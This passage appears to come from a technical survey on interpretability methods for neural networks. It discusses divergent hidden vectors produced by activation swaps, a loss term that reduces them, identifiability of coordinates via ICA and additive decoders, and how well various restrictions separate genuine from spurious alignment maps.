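A swap combines parts of two hidden vectors into a vector that no input may produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such vectors divergent and show that they are hard to avoid. Suppose the normal hidden vectors fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Swaps of single coordinates always stay inside the region of normal vectors only if that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods, including Boundless DAS, and found that in each case the altered vectors differed from the normal ones by more than normal vectors differ among themselves.

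Divergence can be harmless, for example when it lies along a direction that doesn't affect the next layer's output. It can also be harmless when only the sign of one variable matters, but its size normally rises and falls with a second variable. A swap may then produce a combination of values that never otherwise occurs, but the output stays correct as long as the sign is correct. A strict ban on divergence would therefore exclude some legitimate swaps and prevent researchers from testing whether two variables that normally change together are separate.

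A small ReLU network illustrates harmful divergence. It has three hidden units and answers "class A" if their sum is positive. One kind of class-A input activates unit 1, the other kind activates unit 2, and class-B inputs activate none. Grant and colleagues add the average difference between the classes to each class-B vector, and the network then answers "class A". But for one kind of class-B input, only unit 3 is active after this change. No normal input activates unit 3, so the intervention produces the expected answer through a pathway the network never normally uses.

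Such a pathway can also have delayed effects. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can change the answer to a third class, C. This takes a signal above 1.25 in normal states, but only above 0.75 after the intervention. The intervention therefore looks correct unless a test uses a context signal between those two values.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss of DAS:

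L = L_DAS + ε·(½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*))

Here ĥ is the hidden vector after the swap, and h* is the average of normal hidden vectors that have the variable values the swap should produce. The constant ε sets the strength of the new term. In the price-comparison experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding this term with a small ε lowered divergence without reducing IIA.

They also trained small networks on artificial hidden vectors with two meaningful coordinates, ten classes and 16 coordinates of noise. They used a version of the new term that applies only to the variables' subspaces, without the DAS loss. This reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA above 0.99 in both cases. Alignments trained this way also worked better on classes left out of their training. Across the runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on those classes.

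An average of normal vectors can be a poor target, because a point between normal states need not be normal. In the ReLU example, the average of the two class-A vectors gives a sum of exactly 0, so the network doesn't assign it to class A. We saw the same problem with the circle of weekdays. Comparing a swapped vector with individual normal vectors would avoid this problem, though it requires more data.

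Grant and colleagues tested only linear maps, so nobody has shown how well their loss restricts a RevNet. In the four-input network, a strict version of the loss would exclude the lookup table, which sends swapped states to vectors such as (1, 21) that no input produces. It would still allow the equally misleading exclusive-or map, which replaces x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂, because a swap in those coordinates always produces one of the four normal states.

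Parasites can also pass such a check. Sutter and colleagues point out that a swapped vector may fall where the model's states normally lie for other inputs. For instance, a state that leads to a plural verb is normal after a plural subject, even if it is not normal after "the woman". A useful check must therefore test whether the vector is normal for the combination of values that the swap should produce.

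### Coordinates that the data determine

With all the restrictions so far, researchers can still fit the map to the algorithm they hope to find. Alternatively, they can choose the coordinates first, using only the hidden vectors and assumptions about how those vectors arise. The coordinates are identifiable if the data and assumptions determine them up to harmless changes, such as changes in order or scale. A map chosen this way can't store an algorithm's answers, because the algorithm plays no part in choosing it.

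Independent component analysis is the classic example. It assumes that the observed numbers are mixtures of independent sources and tries to recover the sources. Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are

(s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2

When the first new coordinate has its largest value, 1.41, both sources must be 1, so the second new coordinate must be 0. The new coordinates are therefore not independent, so we know this rotation is wrong. But if both sources are Gaussian with equal variance, their joint distribution is round and is the same after every rotation. In the linear case, independence determines the sources up to order, sign and scale if at most one is Gaussian.

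Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this fails when the mixing may be non-linear. Rotating each point of the round Gaussian distribution by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre doesn't change the distribution, so the new coordinates are still independent, but each mixes both sources. The same construction works for other continuous sources, because one can first stretch each source into a Gaussian. Independence alone therefore allows infinitely many solutions, much as the definition of causal abstraction allows infinitely many translations.

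Later work restored identifiability by adding assumptions. Some results recover blocks of coordinates but leave the coordinates inside each block undetermined. One way to do this is with an additive decoder, which computes a separate contribution from each block and sums these contributions.

This remaining freedom can't change the effect of a high-level intervention if each concept depends on one block and interventions set complete blocks. This follows from a theorem by Zaghw and colleagues on maps that don't mix blocks. They also prove that every other map breaks some abstraction, using an example in which each concept is the complete content of its block. This abstraction survives only if each group of new coordinates determines its old block, which is possible only if the map doesn't mix blocks.

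Their experiment with autoencoders shows how to use this. The autoencoders learned two blocks from reconstruction alone, and the researchers then used labelled examples to work out which block belonged to which concept. Many values of a block correspond to the same value of a concept, so to edit a concept, they chose the nearest block value that corresponded to the new concept value.

However, the theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, and nobody has shown that language model activations meet the conditions of an identifiability result. Fixing the coordinates in advance removes one source of error but risks choosing the wrong coordinates. Sparse autoencoders, which also choose features before anyone proposes an algorithm, did worse than DAS on the MIB benchmark.

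### The onion code and the lookup table

A good restriction would admit the scale-based map for onion codes and reject a lookup table. The next table applies four restrictions to three idealised cases: the two-digit onion code, a lookup table like the one we built for the four-input network, and the exclusive-or map.

| Restriction | Onion map | Lookup table | Exclusive-or map |
|---|---|---|---|
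| The map is linear | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| The map has a short description | Admits | Rejects | Admits |
| The map works on new inputs of the same kind | Admits | Rejects | Admits |
| Every swap ends in a state that some input produces | Admits | Rejects | Admits |

The last three restrictions all allow the onion map and exclude the lookup table. The onion intervention on the 64-coordinate GRUs has only about two thousand learned parameters, while there are about 20 trillion possible sequences of nine tokens. It uses the same vector for a symbol at every position, so one could fit it on sequences that never have a certain symbol in third place, then test it on sequences that do. In the two-digit code, changing 3.7 to 3.2 produces the normal state for the digits 3 and 2. The code is also a sum of one contribution per position, as in an additive decoder, though it is an open question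 whether the guarantees for such decoders extend to tokens that share directions.

None of these three restrictions rules out the exclusive-or map, because it is short, general and always leads to normal states. To rule it out while keeping the onion map, we need evidence that doesn't come from swaps. Suppose the second input of the four-input network is 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. The network still returns the first bit, because it ignores the second. We would expect this from an algorithm that just returns the first bit, but we have no reason to expect it from one that starts by computing x₁ ⊕ x₂.

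The onion code also leads to a prediction of this kind. If later tokens have smaller scales, it should take much less random noise in the hidden vector to destroy the last tokens than the first. In the two-digit code, adding 0.2 to 3.7 changes the second digit but not the first. If each position had its own subspace of similar scale, the noise should affect the positions more evenly. Researchers could run this test on the small GRUs without fitting a map.
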